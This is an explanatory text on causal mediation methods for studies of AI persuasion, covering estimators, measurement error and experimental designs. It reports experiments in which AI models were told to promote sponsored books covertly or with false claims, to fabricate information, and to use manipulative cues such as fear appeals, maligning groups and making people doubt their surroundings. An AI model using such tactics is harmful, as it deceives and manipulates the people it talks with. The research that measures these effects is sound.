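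*Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of estimator on 21,600 simulated datasets. Most estimated the total effect well in almost all settings, even when their estimates of the direct and indirect effects had large errors in opposite directions. The robust estimators were usually the most accurate when the evaluator's models were wrong, but they also failed when overlap was severely lacking. Replacing simple regressions with random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, generally increased the error of the non-robust estimators.

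Abécassis and colleagues recommend running several estimators, since disagreement between them can reveal a bad model or poor overlap. Agreement is less informative, because an unmeasured confounder could push all the estimates in the same direction. The paper's simulated data contained no such confounders, but real data may.

Other recent methods use repeated measurements to remove one kind of unmeasured confounding. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Panel Data with Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, analyze changes over time, which cancels out confounders whose influence is constant. *Difference-in-differences for mediation analysis using double machine learning* (2026) instead assumes that outcomes in the groups it compares would have followed parallel trends. If an evaluator measured rapport and attitude halfway through and again at the end, such a method could remove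 confounding by a tendency to rate everything highly, but not by a trait that makes people both warm to the AI and change their attitudes more quickly. In an application to county data, Wu and Xiao also found that a total effect can remain stable while the split into direct and indirect effects changes substantially.

### Sequential g-estimation

If the AI has changed one of rapport's confounders, such as engagement, an evaluator can still estimate a controlled direct effect by sequential g-estimation. In the earlier example with engagement, each additional turn and each additional unit of rapport added 1 point to the rating. People who talked with the new model averaged 8 turns, a rapport of 6 and a rating of 62, compared with 5 turns, a rapport of 4 and a rating of 54 for the old model.

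1. Regress the rating on the assigned AI, rapport, turns and the pre-treatment measures. Rapport's coefficient is 1.
2. Subtract rapport's contribution from each person's rating. The means become 62 − 6 = 56 and 54 − 4 = 50.
3. Compare the arms without adjusting for turns. The difference, 6 points, is the new model's advantage if everyone felt the same rapport.

A single regression can't produce this number. It gives a direct effect of 3 points if it includes turns and 4 if it leaves them out.

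The evaluator should bootstrap all three steps together, because the coefficient from the first step is an estimate. If rapport affects attitude more with one model than with another, the first regression needs an interaction term between model and rapport, and the evaluator has to choose the level of rapport at which to compare the models. An unmeasured confounder of rapport and attitude would still bias the estimate.

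### How measurement error changes the split

Even with the right estimator, random measurement error can make one channel look stronger than another. Here, a measure's reliability is the proportion of the variation in its scores among people in the same arm that reflects real differences. Suppose argument and rapport each account for 3 of the 8 points, and the evaluator measures argument with a reliability of 0.9 and rapport with one of 0.5.

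Random errors average out when the evaluator compares the arms, so the AI's estimated effect on each mediator is correct. But they weaken the link between each person's score and their rating. If the two mediators are uncorrelated within arms, each estimated indirect effect shrinks in proportion to its reliability, and the missing points move to the direct effect:

| | True effect | Estimate if uncorrelated | Estimate if correlated at 0.5 |
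|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Rapport | 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Direct effect | 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that a one-standard-deviation change in either mediator has the same effect on the rating. The estimated effect of argument is then too high, because the evaluator measured argument precisely but rapport badly, and the argument score picks up some of rapport's effect.

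This is a realistic danger for persuasion studies. Evaluators can often count claims in a transcript quite precisely but may measure rapport with only one or two survey questions, which would bias the comparison toward argument. Asking more questions about rapport reduces this bias. If the mediators are uncorrelated, the evaluator can also divide each estimate by its mediator's reliability. This correction turns the estimate of 1.5 back into 3 but doubles the width of its confidence interval.

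### AI shopping assistants

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applied the product of coefficients to AI persuasion in a shopping task. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search engine or one of five AI models. They randomly designated as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw.

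| Arm | How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | Listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Open persuasion | The AI had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Labeled persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | The same as open persuasion, with instructions to hide the intent | 40.7% |

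"Open" means only that the AI was not instructed to hide what it was doing; participants in that arm received no warning either. Concealment made the AI less persuasive by 20.5 percentage points, and the mediation analysis was meant to explain this drop.

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven strategies. Six promote a book, for example by linking it to the reader's tastes (personalization) or making false claims in its favor. The other five disparage a book, for example by adding caveats (active hedging) or describing it flatly to make it unappealing (understated description). Three AI judges coded every description, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. The mediator was the difference between how often the AI used a strategy for sponsored books and how often it used it for other books in the same conversation.

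Understated description illustrates the method. In the open arm, the AI gave flat descriptions to other books 42 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. Concealment reduced this gap to 8 points, a change of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. A one-unit increase on that scale was associated with an 18.9-point higher chance of choosing a sponsored book, so understated description accounts for about 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 points of the difference between the arms. The same calculation gives about 3.8 points for personalization and 3.6 for active hedging. Active hedging had the largest coefficient of the three, but it explains less of the difference because concealment changed it less.

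All eleven strategies together accounted for 11.8 of the 20.5 points, or 57%. Salvi and colleagues then repeated the analysis with measures of language, such as word count and how confident the AI sounded, and finally with both sets:

| Mediators in the model | Points they account for | Points left over | Share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven strategies | 11.8 | 8.8 | 57% | 26% to 103% |
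| Language measures | 15.4 | 5.1 | 75% | 35% to 137% |
| Both | 18.9 | 1.5 | 92% | 48% to 163% |

The share rose from 57% to 92% without any change in the conversations or the choices people made. The "points left over" are the direct effect, so a longer list of mediators will often make it smaller. The first two rows can't be added together because they partly measure the same thing. An AI that describes a book flatly also writes fewer words about it. Adding the rows would give 27.2 points, more than the total of 20.5.

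Even a share of 100% would not show how the persuasion worked. The instruction to conceal could influence participants only through what the AI wrote and which books it showed them, so a complete enough description of the conversations should account for the whole difference. The strategies also don't correspond to the argument and relationship channels, so the 57% is not an estimate of how much influence passed through argument. For example, linking a book to a reader's tastes may give her a good reason to choose it, make her feel understood, or both.

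Salvi and colleagues describe the coefficients as partial associations, not causal effects, because the AI chose its strategies in response to the conversation. For example, a reader who writes "surprise me" gives the AI room to promote a book and may also have few preferences of her own. Strategy use and choice would then be correlated even if the strategy had no effect. The AI's earlier messages may also affect what readers write, which would make readers' messages a treatment-induced confounder.

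The total difference between these two arms may also be biased, because the open arm was part of a study in January 2026 and the concealed arm was part of another in February. Random assignment within each study doesn't guarantee that participants were comparable across the two. The recruitment and the task were similar, which makes a large bias less likely.

The share of an effect due to a mediator is hard to estimate when the total effect is unclear. The difference between open and labeled persuasion was only 5.7 points and not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the share due to strategies ran from −242% to 355%.

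### What a null indirect effect shows

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a study of 274 people, some participants played LLMimic, a role-playing exercise, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated purpose, or book a featured hotel. It succeeded with 48% of those who had played LLMimic and 59% of those who had watched the video. After adjustment for background measures, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the LLMimic group (p = 0.045).

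The researchers expected AI literacy or trust in AI to explain the difference. LLMimic raised literacy scores, but people with higher scores were not noticeably harder to persuade, and the standardized indirect effect through literacy was −0.01 (p = 0.72). The indirect effect through trust was also close to zero. Participants answered the literacy and trust questions before the persuasion began, so being persuaded could not have changed their answers. This is an advantage over studies that measure trust afterward, including the warmth experiment that found almost no mediation through trust.

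The result doesn't support the idea that LLMimic worked by raising literacy scores, but it also doesn't show that understanding AI offers no protection. Participants rated their own abilities, and LLMimic raised some ratings much more than others. On a seven-point scale, the two groups differed by 1.1 points on data literacy but by only about 0.1 on recognizing when AI influences them and on preventing it, the two abilities that seem most relevant to resisting persuasion.

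The scale's reliability was 0.79, so in an ordinary regression random measurement error would shrink an indirect effect by about a fifth. The study's model corrected for this error by treating literacy as a latent variable, but that correction does not help if the questions measure the wrong ability. Confounding could also have hidden an effect. If enthusiastic users of AI rate their literacy highly and also tend to follow its advice, literacy will look less protective than it is.

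Trust fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both the exercise and the video discussed AI's limitations. If lower trust protects people, it may have protected both groups about equally, and comparing the groups would not detect that effect.

The sample was also small for this purpose. A study that can barely detect a total effect usually can't rule out a substantial indirect effect through a particular mediator. The width of the confidence interval is therefore more informative than the p-value. If the total effect is 8 points and the interval for the indirect effect runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the mediator probably matters little, provided the assumptions hold and the measure is good. If the interval runs from −4 to 4, half of the total effect could still pass through the mediator.

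## Judging correlations between message features and belief change

Much of the evidence on how AI persuades comes from the AI's messages. Researchers code transcripts for a feature, such as the number of claims or appeals to fear, and check whether beliefs changed more where the feature was more common. The feature is a candidate mediator, as rapport is, and coders can measure it without asking participants anything. But experimenters usually randomize the AI or its instructions, not the feature itself, and the AI's words also depend on what each participant says.

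### Arms, conversations and turns

Researchers look for correlations between message features and belief change at three levels. Across experimental arms, they check whether the prompts or models that produce more claims on average also change attitudes more on average. Across conversations, they check whether people who heard more claims changed their minds more. Across turns, they check whether a person's attitude moves more after a reply that contains the feature being studied.

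Correlations at the three levels can contradict each other. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns the new model either an ordinary prompt or one that asks for many facts. Half the participants are receptive and half are doubters. The model answers objections with further claims, so doubters hear more claims. Each claim actually adds 0.4 points to any participant's final rating.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for facts |
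|---|---|---|
| Receptive participants | 6 claims, rating 66 | 16 claims, rating 70 |
| Doubters | 14 claims, rating 50 | 24 claims, rating 54 |
| Average | 10 claims, rating 58 | 20 claims, rating 62 |

Across the arms, 10 extra claims go with 4 extra points, which gives the correct estimate of 0.4 points per claim. Within either arm, doubters hear 8 more claims and finish 16 points lower, so each claim appears to lower the outcome by 2 points. A regression that pools all the conversations and ignores the arm gives −0.54 points per claim. Adjusting for starting attitudes would help only to the extent that they identify the doubters.

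Comparing the arms works here because the prompts change only the number of claims. Suppose the second prompt also made the model sound more certain, and the added certainty produced all 4 points. The averages would be the same, but the true effect of a claim would be zero.

Comparing turns within a conversation removes the influence of stable traits such as agreeableness, because each person is compared with herself, but the model may still adapt to the participant from turn to turn. If it offers its best evidence when a participant starts to waver, the evidence will appear just before a change that was already under way. Researchers would also have to interrupt the conversation at every turn to ask about the person's attitude.

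Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by intervening on the turns. They trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicts belief change from the conversation so far, and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. They randomized whether this selection was used, so the resulting gain of 2.3 points in open models is a causal effect of choosing replies this way. This randomization does not identify which features of the chosen replies produced the gain.

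### Claim density across prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the best-known correlation across arms. They randomly gave the AI one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they told it to use a strategy such as storytelling, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. The facts prompt worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which the AI draws out the person's views before arguing.

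GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77 and a slope of 0.30 points per claim. The 95% interval is 0.23 to 0.38 for the slope, but 0.09 to 0.99 for the correlation. With 76,977 participants, each prompt's average is precise, but there are only eight prompts, each tested in four sets of conversations.

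The researchers averaged by prompt because they had randomized the prompts. This protects the comparison from the doubters in the example above, but not from the other things a prompt changes. An AI that spends its first turns asking about someone's views has less time for claims in a short conversation, but it also starts arguing later and may seem less sure of its position. The 0.30 is therefore the effect of a claim only if the prompts' other differences don't affect belief change or are unrelated to claim density.

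The reward model provides a rough check on the claim-density account. It added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which is consistent with that account, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. But at 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or a better tone.

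A further analysis covered every randomized condition, including the model, its training and its prompt. A machine-learning model predicted each condition's claim density, and a regression then used these predictions to explain attitudes. Claim density explained 44% of the explainable variation between conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' own post-training, or that plus the reward model. These figures describe differences in persuasion between conditions and leave out whatever all the conditions have in common, so they do not measure the share of persuasion that passes through claims.

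The average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved attitudes by 9.4 points. If each claim causes 0.30 points of that change, and the relationship stays linear down to zero claims, the claims account for only 1.7 points. The rest need not come from rapport or trust, because an AI can also argue with reasons and values that nobody can fact-check. Experiments that directly restrict how much the AI can write offer a stronger test.

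### Accuracy and persuasion

The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Participants in the facts-prompt conversations therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. The reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims in open models by 2.2 percentage points.

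The correlation between inaccuracy and persuasion doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better. A model told to give more facts may run out of true ones, so the same instruction could increase both persuasion and inaccuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself persuades by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This changed persuasion by −0.7 points compared with the ordinary facts prompt (p = 0.157), which implies a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 0.3. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

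Both results favor the by-product explanation. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that lies much more often. Another limitation is that GPT-4o counted the claims. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, but the 198 messages in that check all came from one release of GPT-4o, so an error that varied from model to model could have gone unnoticed.

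### Claude's language of conviction

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked for the explanation in differences between conversations. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid extra for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

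Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when that answer was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. Random assignment supports interpreting these gaps as total effects.

Liu and colleagues used the product of coefficients to explain the overall gap. They tested five features of the persuaders' text, including three kinds of words that express certainty or doubt: maximizers like "completely", boosters like "deeply", and hedges like "maybe".

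| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Predicted compliance? | Indirect effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Higher | Yes | 6.5 (−0.02 to 12.2) |
| Maximizers | Higher | Yes | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) |
| Boosters | Lower | No | 0.05 (−0.8 to 0.9) |
| Hedges | Lower | No | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.3) |
| Positive sentiment | No clear difference | Yes | −0.15 (−0.5 to 0.1) |

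Each row comes from a separate model. When one model included all five features, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of the 7.9-point total difference and were the only feature whose individual indirect effect remained significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's advantage may be related to its tendency to make extremely confident claims.

The evidence for this is weaker than the label "conviction" suggests. It depends on only one of the three word lists, maximizers, since Claude used fewer boosters than the human persuaders and hedging didn't predict compliance. Maximizers have the only indirect effect whose interval excludes zero, but the estimate for the number of words is larger, at 4.8 points in the joint model, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14, so message lengths in the two arms probably overlap little, which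 makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of everything else about Claude.

Whether the persuader argued for the right answer may also be a confounder. Some quiz takers happened to get more questions on which the persuader did so, and people complied far more often on those. If persuaders write "definitely" more often when arguing for the right answer, the word will predict compliance even if it persuades nobody. An evaluator could reduce this confounding by analyzing each question separately and adjusting for whether the persuader argued for the right answer.

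Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may be proxies for features they didn't measure, and that counting words ignores how persuaders used them. Their follow-up with DeepSeek v3 illustrates the problem. On the question types common to both studies, DeepSeek's total advantage over humans was about zero, which the analysis split into an indirect effect of +3.2 points through the five features and a direct effect of −4.6. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so something else in its messages presumably made them less persuasive. This comparison with humans is also weaker than Claude's, because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment and participants weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments.

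### Manipulative cues in the DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues report both a randomized comparison and observed correlations, so readers can see what each contributes. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The relevant randomized comparison is between two AI arms, one instructed to use manipulative cues (which they call "explicit steering") and one without that instruction.

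On public policy, the share of replies containing cues rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but outcomes did not change significantly. In finance, steering increased the proportion of people whose existing belief grew stronger, but not the proportion who switched sides or committed money. In health, it increased the proportion who switched sides. The researchers measured cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known how much steering changed the model's language in finance and health, where it did change some outcomes.

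Because the researchers randomized steering, these comparisons estimate the effect of the instruction, but they don't isolate the effect of the cues. The model without explicit steering was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive participants, so the arms may have differed in accuracy as well as in cues. If some cues increase persuasion and others reduce it, an instruction that increases both kinds could leave average persuasion unchanged.

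The correlations seem to fit this last possibility. Belief change was less likely in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where the model maligned some group or made people doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly related to behavior, such as donating money.

But the model chose when to use each cue. It may have appealed to fear mostly when a participant remained unconvinced, in which case the participant's resistance caused the appeal. Participants who kept arguing past the five-turn minimum also gave the model more chances to use any cue. And the model may have maligned a group more often with people who had already complained about that group and were ready to agree. Each of these patterns would produce correlations even if the cues had no effect.

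The randomized comparison is therefore better evidence on whether telling this model to manipulate makes it more persuasive. In the policy studies, any such effect was too small to detect. The correlations are useful for choosing which cues to test next. But a developer who relied on them to remove appeals to fear from a model, or to add such appeals to make it safer, would be acting on an untested explanation. Akbulut and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that how often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds need to be measured separately.

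### Treating a text feature as the treatment

An evaluator can stop the text from adapting to the reader by writing the messages in advance and assigning them at random. A statistical literature on "text as treatment" covers what such an experiment reveals about one feature of the messages. Fong and Grimmer (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, showed that randomizing texts isn't enough to isolate that feature's effect, because another feature of the same texts may be responsible for the result.

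An earlier experiment by the same two political scientists illustrates the difficulty. They collected 1,246 biographies of political candidates from Wikipedia and had 1,886 voters rate up to four each, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Biographies that mention military service tend to get warmer ratings, but they may also differ from the others in length, in the candidate's education or in what they say about family. Random assignment ensures that the voters who read them resemble other voters, but it doesn't remove such differences between the biographies.

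To attribute the difference to military service, researchers have to assume that no unmeasured feature both accompanies it and affects the ratings. Measuring and adjusting for other features makes this assumption more plausible, as does using many versions of the text. Fong and Grimmer did the latter in their experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They combined two or three arguments at a time, each with many possible wordings, allowing over 500,000 texts. An argument about American commitments therefore appeared with a variety of other arguments, in many wordings.

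Researchers often choose which features to measure after reading the texts. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call the rule that turns a text into a measurement a codebook function. They show that developing the codebook on the same data used to estimate effects causes two problems. Researchers may pick a feature that correlates with persuasion only by chance. If they test 40 features unrelated to persuasion at the 5% level, for instance, about two will look significant. The codebook may also depend on which participants got which texts, so changing one person's text could change how the researchers code everyone else's.

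Their remedy is to split the sample, develop the codebook on one part, fix it, and estimate the effect on the other. In a persuasion study, the evaluator could read half of the transcripts, decide that "answers the objection directly" looks promising, and test it on the remaining half. The split protects against chance findings, but any confounder will be in both halves. The evaluator still has to assume that no unmeasured feature that affects belief change is correlated with the chosen one.

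*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) proposes using a language model's internal representations of texts to adjust for features that nobody has listed. An open model, such as Llama 3, writes or reproduces the texts, and the researchers save its representation of each one, which consists of the numbers from which it produces the words. After readers rate the texts, a neural network compresses these numbers into a short summary of whatever predicts the ratings, apart from the feature of interest. The researchers then compare texts that have similar summaries but differ in that feature.

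Researchers can't adjust for a text's whole representation, because it determines the text and so whether the feature is present. No text with the feature would then have a comparable text without it. They have to adjust instead for a summary of the representation that leaves out the feature but keeps everything that confounds its relationship with belief change.

This requires separability, the assumption that the feature can be changed without changing the confounding features. The assumption is plausible for military service, since one can imagine the same biography with and without it. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, say that separability fails for a text's ideological orientation, because changing the orientation also changes the rhetoric, framing and content. They recommend defining the feature broadly enough to include everything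 that must change with it. For claim density, that might mean studying "more claims in a longer message" as one feature, or replacing claims with equally long passages that contain none.

The evaluator can check for overlap by estimating how likely each text is to have the feature, given its summary. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 indicate too little overlap. Passing this check doesn't prove separability, and the summary may still miss a confounder.

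Balancing the texts in advance is difficult because asking an AI for "the same message but more confident" rarely changes confidence alone. Imai and Nakamura point out that language models learn which words go together in real texts, so an instruction that changes one concept can change others. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) finds the same risk when researchers steer a text feature. It also describes why correcting for this afterward is difficult. Adjusting for a detailed numerical description of the text removes the variation in the feature itself, while adjusting for a crude one leaves confounders in place.

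Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, address the problem before the experiment begins. They generate many texts and then sample them so that those with and without the feature are otherwise similar. If confident messages tend to be longer, for example, the sample would include more short confident messages and long hesitant ones. The method doesn't need access to the AI's internals, so it also works with proprietary models. But it makes the texts similar only in the attributes that the researchers' numerical description captures, and any other difference remains part of the estimated effect.

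Balancing also means the estimate may not apply to the messages people usually see, since short confident messages may be rare in real use. A random sample of the AI's natural output would better represent what people see, but it would reproduce the correlations that made the feature hard to isolate.

### Why conversations are harder than messages

Researchers developed these methods for finished texts that they assign at random. Nakamura and Imai extend them to sequences, such as the sentences of a message, and allow an early feature to influence what comes later. They applied the method to the Hong Kong texts and found that the effect of mentioning American commitments depended on where in the text the mention appeared, which an average over whole messages would not show.

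The extension still relies on random assignment of the entire sequence. In a live conversation, the participant writes part of the text, and the AI's replies depend on what she writes. Two people who get the same model and prompt can therefore read very different arguments for reasons that also affect their final attitudes. A full transcript doesn't solve this, because it contains only what a participant chose to reveal about her doubts.

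If the AI writes its opening message before the participant has said anything, and the model wasn't given her earlier survey answers, she can't have influenced that message. Evaluators can then analyze its features with the methods above. For later turns, they can have the AI prepare several replies that differ in one feature and pick one at random. This keeps the choice from depending on whether the participant is wavering, but the replies must be alike in other respects for a difference in belief change to be due to that feature.

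## Designing experiments that randomize the mediator

When an evaluator only measures rapport, it can appear to persuade people even if it doesn't, because agreeable people may both feel more rapport and change their minds more easily. If the evaluator randomly assigns participants to a warm or neutral AI, agreeable people will be equally common in both groups, apart from chance. The evaluator also chooses the AI's tone before the conversation begins, so the tone can't be a result of a change in the participant's attitude.

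Even in a randomized experiment, warmth that an evaluator imposes may have a different effect from the warmth a new model shows on its own, and an instruction to be warm may change much more than warmth.

### A two-by-two experiment

In a factorial design, the evaluator randomizes two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs. Suppose an AI argues for the policy in four versions, which move attitudes by these average amounts:

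| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 1 | 7 |
| Warm tone | 2 | 9 |

Evidence adds 6 points in a neutral tone (7 − 1) and 7 in a warm one (9 − 2). Warmth adds 1 point without evidence (2 − 1) and 2 with it (9 − 7). Using both moves attitudes 8 points further than using neither (9 − 1). Evidence alone accounts for 6 of those points and warmth alone for 1. The remaining point is the interaction, which can't be attributed to either channel alone because it appears only when the AI combines them.

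The usual summary reports only the average effect of each feature, which hides the interaction between them. Evidence adds 6.5 points averaged over both tones, and warmth adds 1.5 averaged over both levels of evidence. These effects add up to 8 only because averaging gives half of the interaction to each feature, so a study should report the average for each of the four combinations of evidence and tone.

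The estimates are controlled effects, because the evaluator fixes one feature at the same level for everyone and then changes the other. A natural indirect effect depends on how much warmth each person would get from each model. Suppose that in ordinary use the new model always gives evidence and is warm to 40% of people, while the old model is warm to nobody. Warmth would then account for about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points of the new model's advantage, not 2, if the people it is warm to respond to warmth as much as everyone else does. The factorial experiment can't test this assumption or measure how often either model is warm in ordinary use.

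An interaction isn't evidence of mediation either. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) discusses an experiment that used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the brain while people accepted or rejected offers of money. The pulses had a larger effect when the offers were unfair, so brain activity and unfairness interacted, but this doesn't establish that unfair offers influence people through that part of the brain. Similarly, evidence may persuade better when the AI's tone is warm, even if the evidence doesn't make the AI seem warmer.

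### The parallel design

Imai and colleagues compare several designs that try to recover the natural indirect effect. In the parallel design, the evaluator randomly splits participants between two experiments. In one, the evaluator randomizes only the AI, which gives the total effect. In the other, the evaluator randomizes both the AI and the mediator, which gives the AI's direct effect with the mediator fixed. If the total effect is 8 points and the direct effect is 5, the indirect effect is 3, provided that two assumptions hold:

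- Consistency: people respond to a given level of rapport in the same way whether it arose by itself or the evaluator produced it.
- No interaction: for each person, the AI's direct effect is the same at every level of rapport.

The second experiment can show that the no-interaction assumption is false. If the new model's average advantage is 5 points at low rapport and 7 at high rapport, its effect on some people must depend on rapport. Equal averages don't prove the assumption true, because it must hold for each person.

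Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the average direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator, but subtracting it from the total effect still gives the wrong indirect effect. Put in terms of rapport, half the participants feel rapport only with the new model. They agree with the new model if they feel rapport, and with the old one if they don't. The other half feel rapport only with the old model, and agree with the old model if they feel rapport and with the new one if they don't. Everyone therefore agrees with whichever model they get, and the total effect is zero. When the evaluator sets rapport at random, half the participants agree in every arm, so the direct effect also appears to be zero, and subtraction gives an indirect effect of zero. But if the new model had evoked only the rapport that each person feels with the old one, nobody would have agreed with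 it. The true indirect effect is therefore 100 percentage points, and a direct effect of −100 points cancels it.

Guanglei Hong, a discussant of the paper, proposed a version that doesn't need the no-interaction assumption. The evaluator uses the first experiment to estimate how likely each kind of person is to feel high rapport with each model, then assigns high rapport with those probabilities in the second. Weighting the results gives the in-between outcome. However, the traits used to estimate the probabilities have to capture everything that connects a person's natural rapport to her response, which is the cross-world condition again.

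Another discussant, Fabrizia Mealli, doubted that consistency often holds when researchers manipulate a person's inner state. How someone would react to each model is more like a fixed trait than something a researcher can adjust without side effects. Mealli found the designs most convincing when the manipulation doesn't act on people directly, as in studies of discrimination. This is a good reason to manipulate what the AI writes, which an evaluator can inspect, and to be cautious about claims that an experiment has set what participants feel.

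### Encouragement and bounds

An evaluator can set an AI's tone but can only encourage rapport, which the parallel encouragement design allows for. In the design's second experiment, the evaluator randomizes the AI and whether participants are encouraged toward more rapport, toward less, or not at all, then measures rapport and attitude.

This design requires that the push change attitudes only through rapport, and that it move nobody's rapport in the wrong direction. Both conditions can fail, as in an example from Imai and colleagues where people write about a frightening experience to raise their anxiety before reading a news story about immigration. Some might take the task as a hint that the study is about the dangers of immigration, and others might feel calmer after writing. An AI's friendliness can also backfire, as it did with the DebunkBot users who thought the bot was naive.

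The results apply most directly to compliers, the people whose rapport responds to the push. A different push may have different compliers. Carlo Berzuini, also a discussant, questioned whether being a complier is a stable trait, since a person who reacts to a stimulus today may not react to it next week.

Even when its assumptions hold, this design generally gives only bounds on the indirect effect, meaning the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The same is true of the parallel design without the no-interaction assumption. Imai and colleagues calculated the bounds for a simulated population based on the immigration news experiment, with anxiety as the mediator and opposition to immigration as the outcome. In that population, the true indirect effect with the negative story in place was 30 percentage points overall and 39 for compliers.

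| Design | Lowest possible indirect effect | Highest possible indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the story randomized | −17.5 | 82.5 |
| Parallel | 9.0 | 69.3 |
| Parallel encouragement, everyone | 2.6 | 71.8 |
| Parallel encouragement, compliers | 8.9 | 68.6 |

Randomizing or encouraging the mediator showed that the effect was positive, which randomizing only the story could not do. But the ranges are at least about 60 points wide, so the size of the effect remains highly uncertain. With the comparison story, the true effect was close to zero, and none of the designs could determine its sign. These bounds apply to yes-or-no measures. If an outcome has no upper or lower limit, the parallel design gives no bounds without a further assumption.

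### The crossover design

In the crossover design, each participant talks with both models in random order. The evaluator measures rapport and attitude in the first round, then holds rapport at its first-round level while the participant talks with the other model. For people who start with the old model, the second round gives the in-between outcome, which is their attitude after talking with the new model with rapport held at the level they reached with the old one.

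In the running example, people who start with the new model finish at 62 on average. Those who get it second, with their rapport held at the old model's level, should finish at 59. The 3-point difference is the natural indirect effect. The calculation allows interactions, but it requires consistency and no influence of the first round on the second.

The second requirement is very hard to meet in persuasion studies because a changed belief persists. People convinced by the first model start the next conversation with their new belief and have already heard most of the arguments. If this carry-over raises the second-round average from 59 to 64, the estimated indirect effect is 62 − 64 = −2 points, while the true effect is 62 − 59 = 3 points.

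Evaluators can test for carry-over by not manipulating rapport for a random group in the second round and comparing that group with people who got the same model in the first round. One survey that asked people about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants two weeks apart found little carry-over, but it changed only the kind of immigrant in the question and didn't try to persuade anyone. A two-week gap won't help if the first conversation had a lasting effect. Using a different policy in each round avoids measuring a belief that the first conversation already changed, but people's opinion of chatbots may still carry over, and one policy may be easier to argue for than the other.

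Imai and colleagues suggest a way to study hiring discrimination without using the same person twice. Researchers would take real résumés from black applicants, change only the names to ones that sound white, and send the two versions to different employers. An evaluator could similarly take the old model's opening messages, keep their tone, replace their arguments with the new model's, and show the original and altered messages to different people. This would preserve the old model's natural tone, but not the rapport that each reader would naturally feel. This design works best for openings that the model wrote without knowing anything about the reader.

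In a crossover encouragement design, the evaluator encourages a random subset of participants to return to their first-round level of rapport. With yes-or-no measures, this design identifies the indirect effect exactly, but only for people who respond to the encouragement. It has the same problem with carry-over.

### Telling participants about the mediator

Political scientists often use a simpler design, which Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen analyzed formally. People may rate a black and a white court nominee differently because they guess that the two belong to different parties. Researchers therefore tell a randomly chosen part of the sample the nominee's party and see how much the difference in ratings changes.

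In a persuasion study, the mediator might be how accurate participants believe the AI to be. The evaluator randomly assigns participants to the old or new model and, separately, randomizes whether they read a statement saying that independent checkers found 80% of the AI's claims correct. The statement should be true of both models. Suppose the new model's persuasive advantage over the old one is 8 points without the statement and 6 with it. If everyone who reads the statement believes it, then at a believed accuracy of 80%, the controlled direct effect is 6 points and the portion eliminated is the remaining 2.

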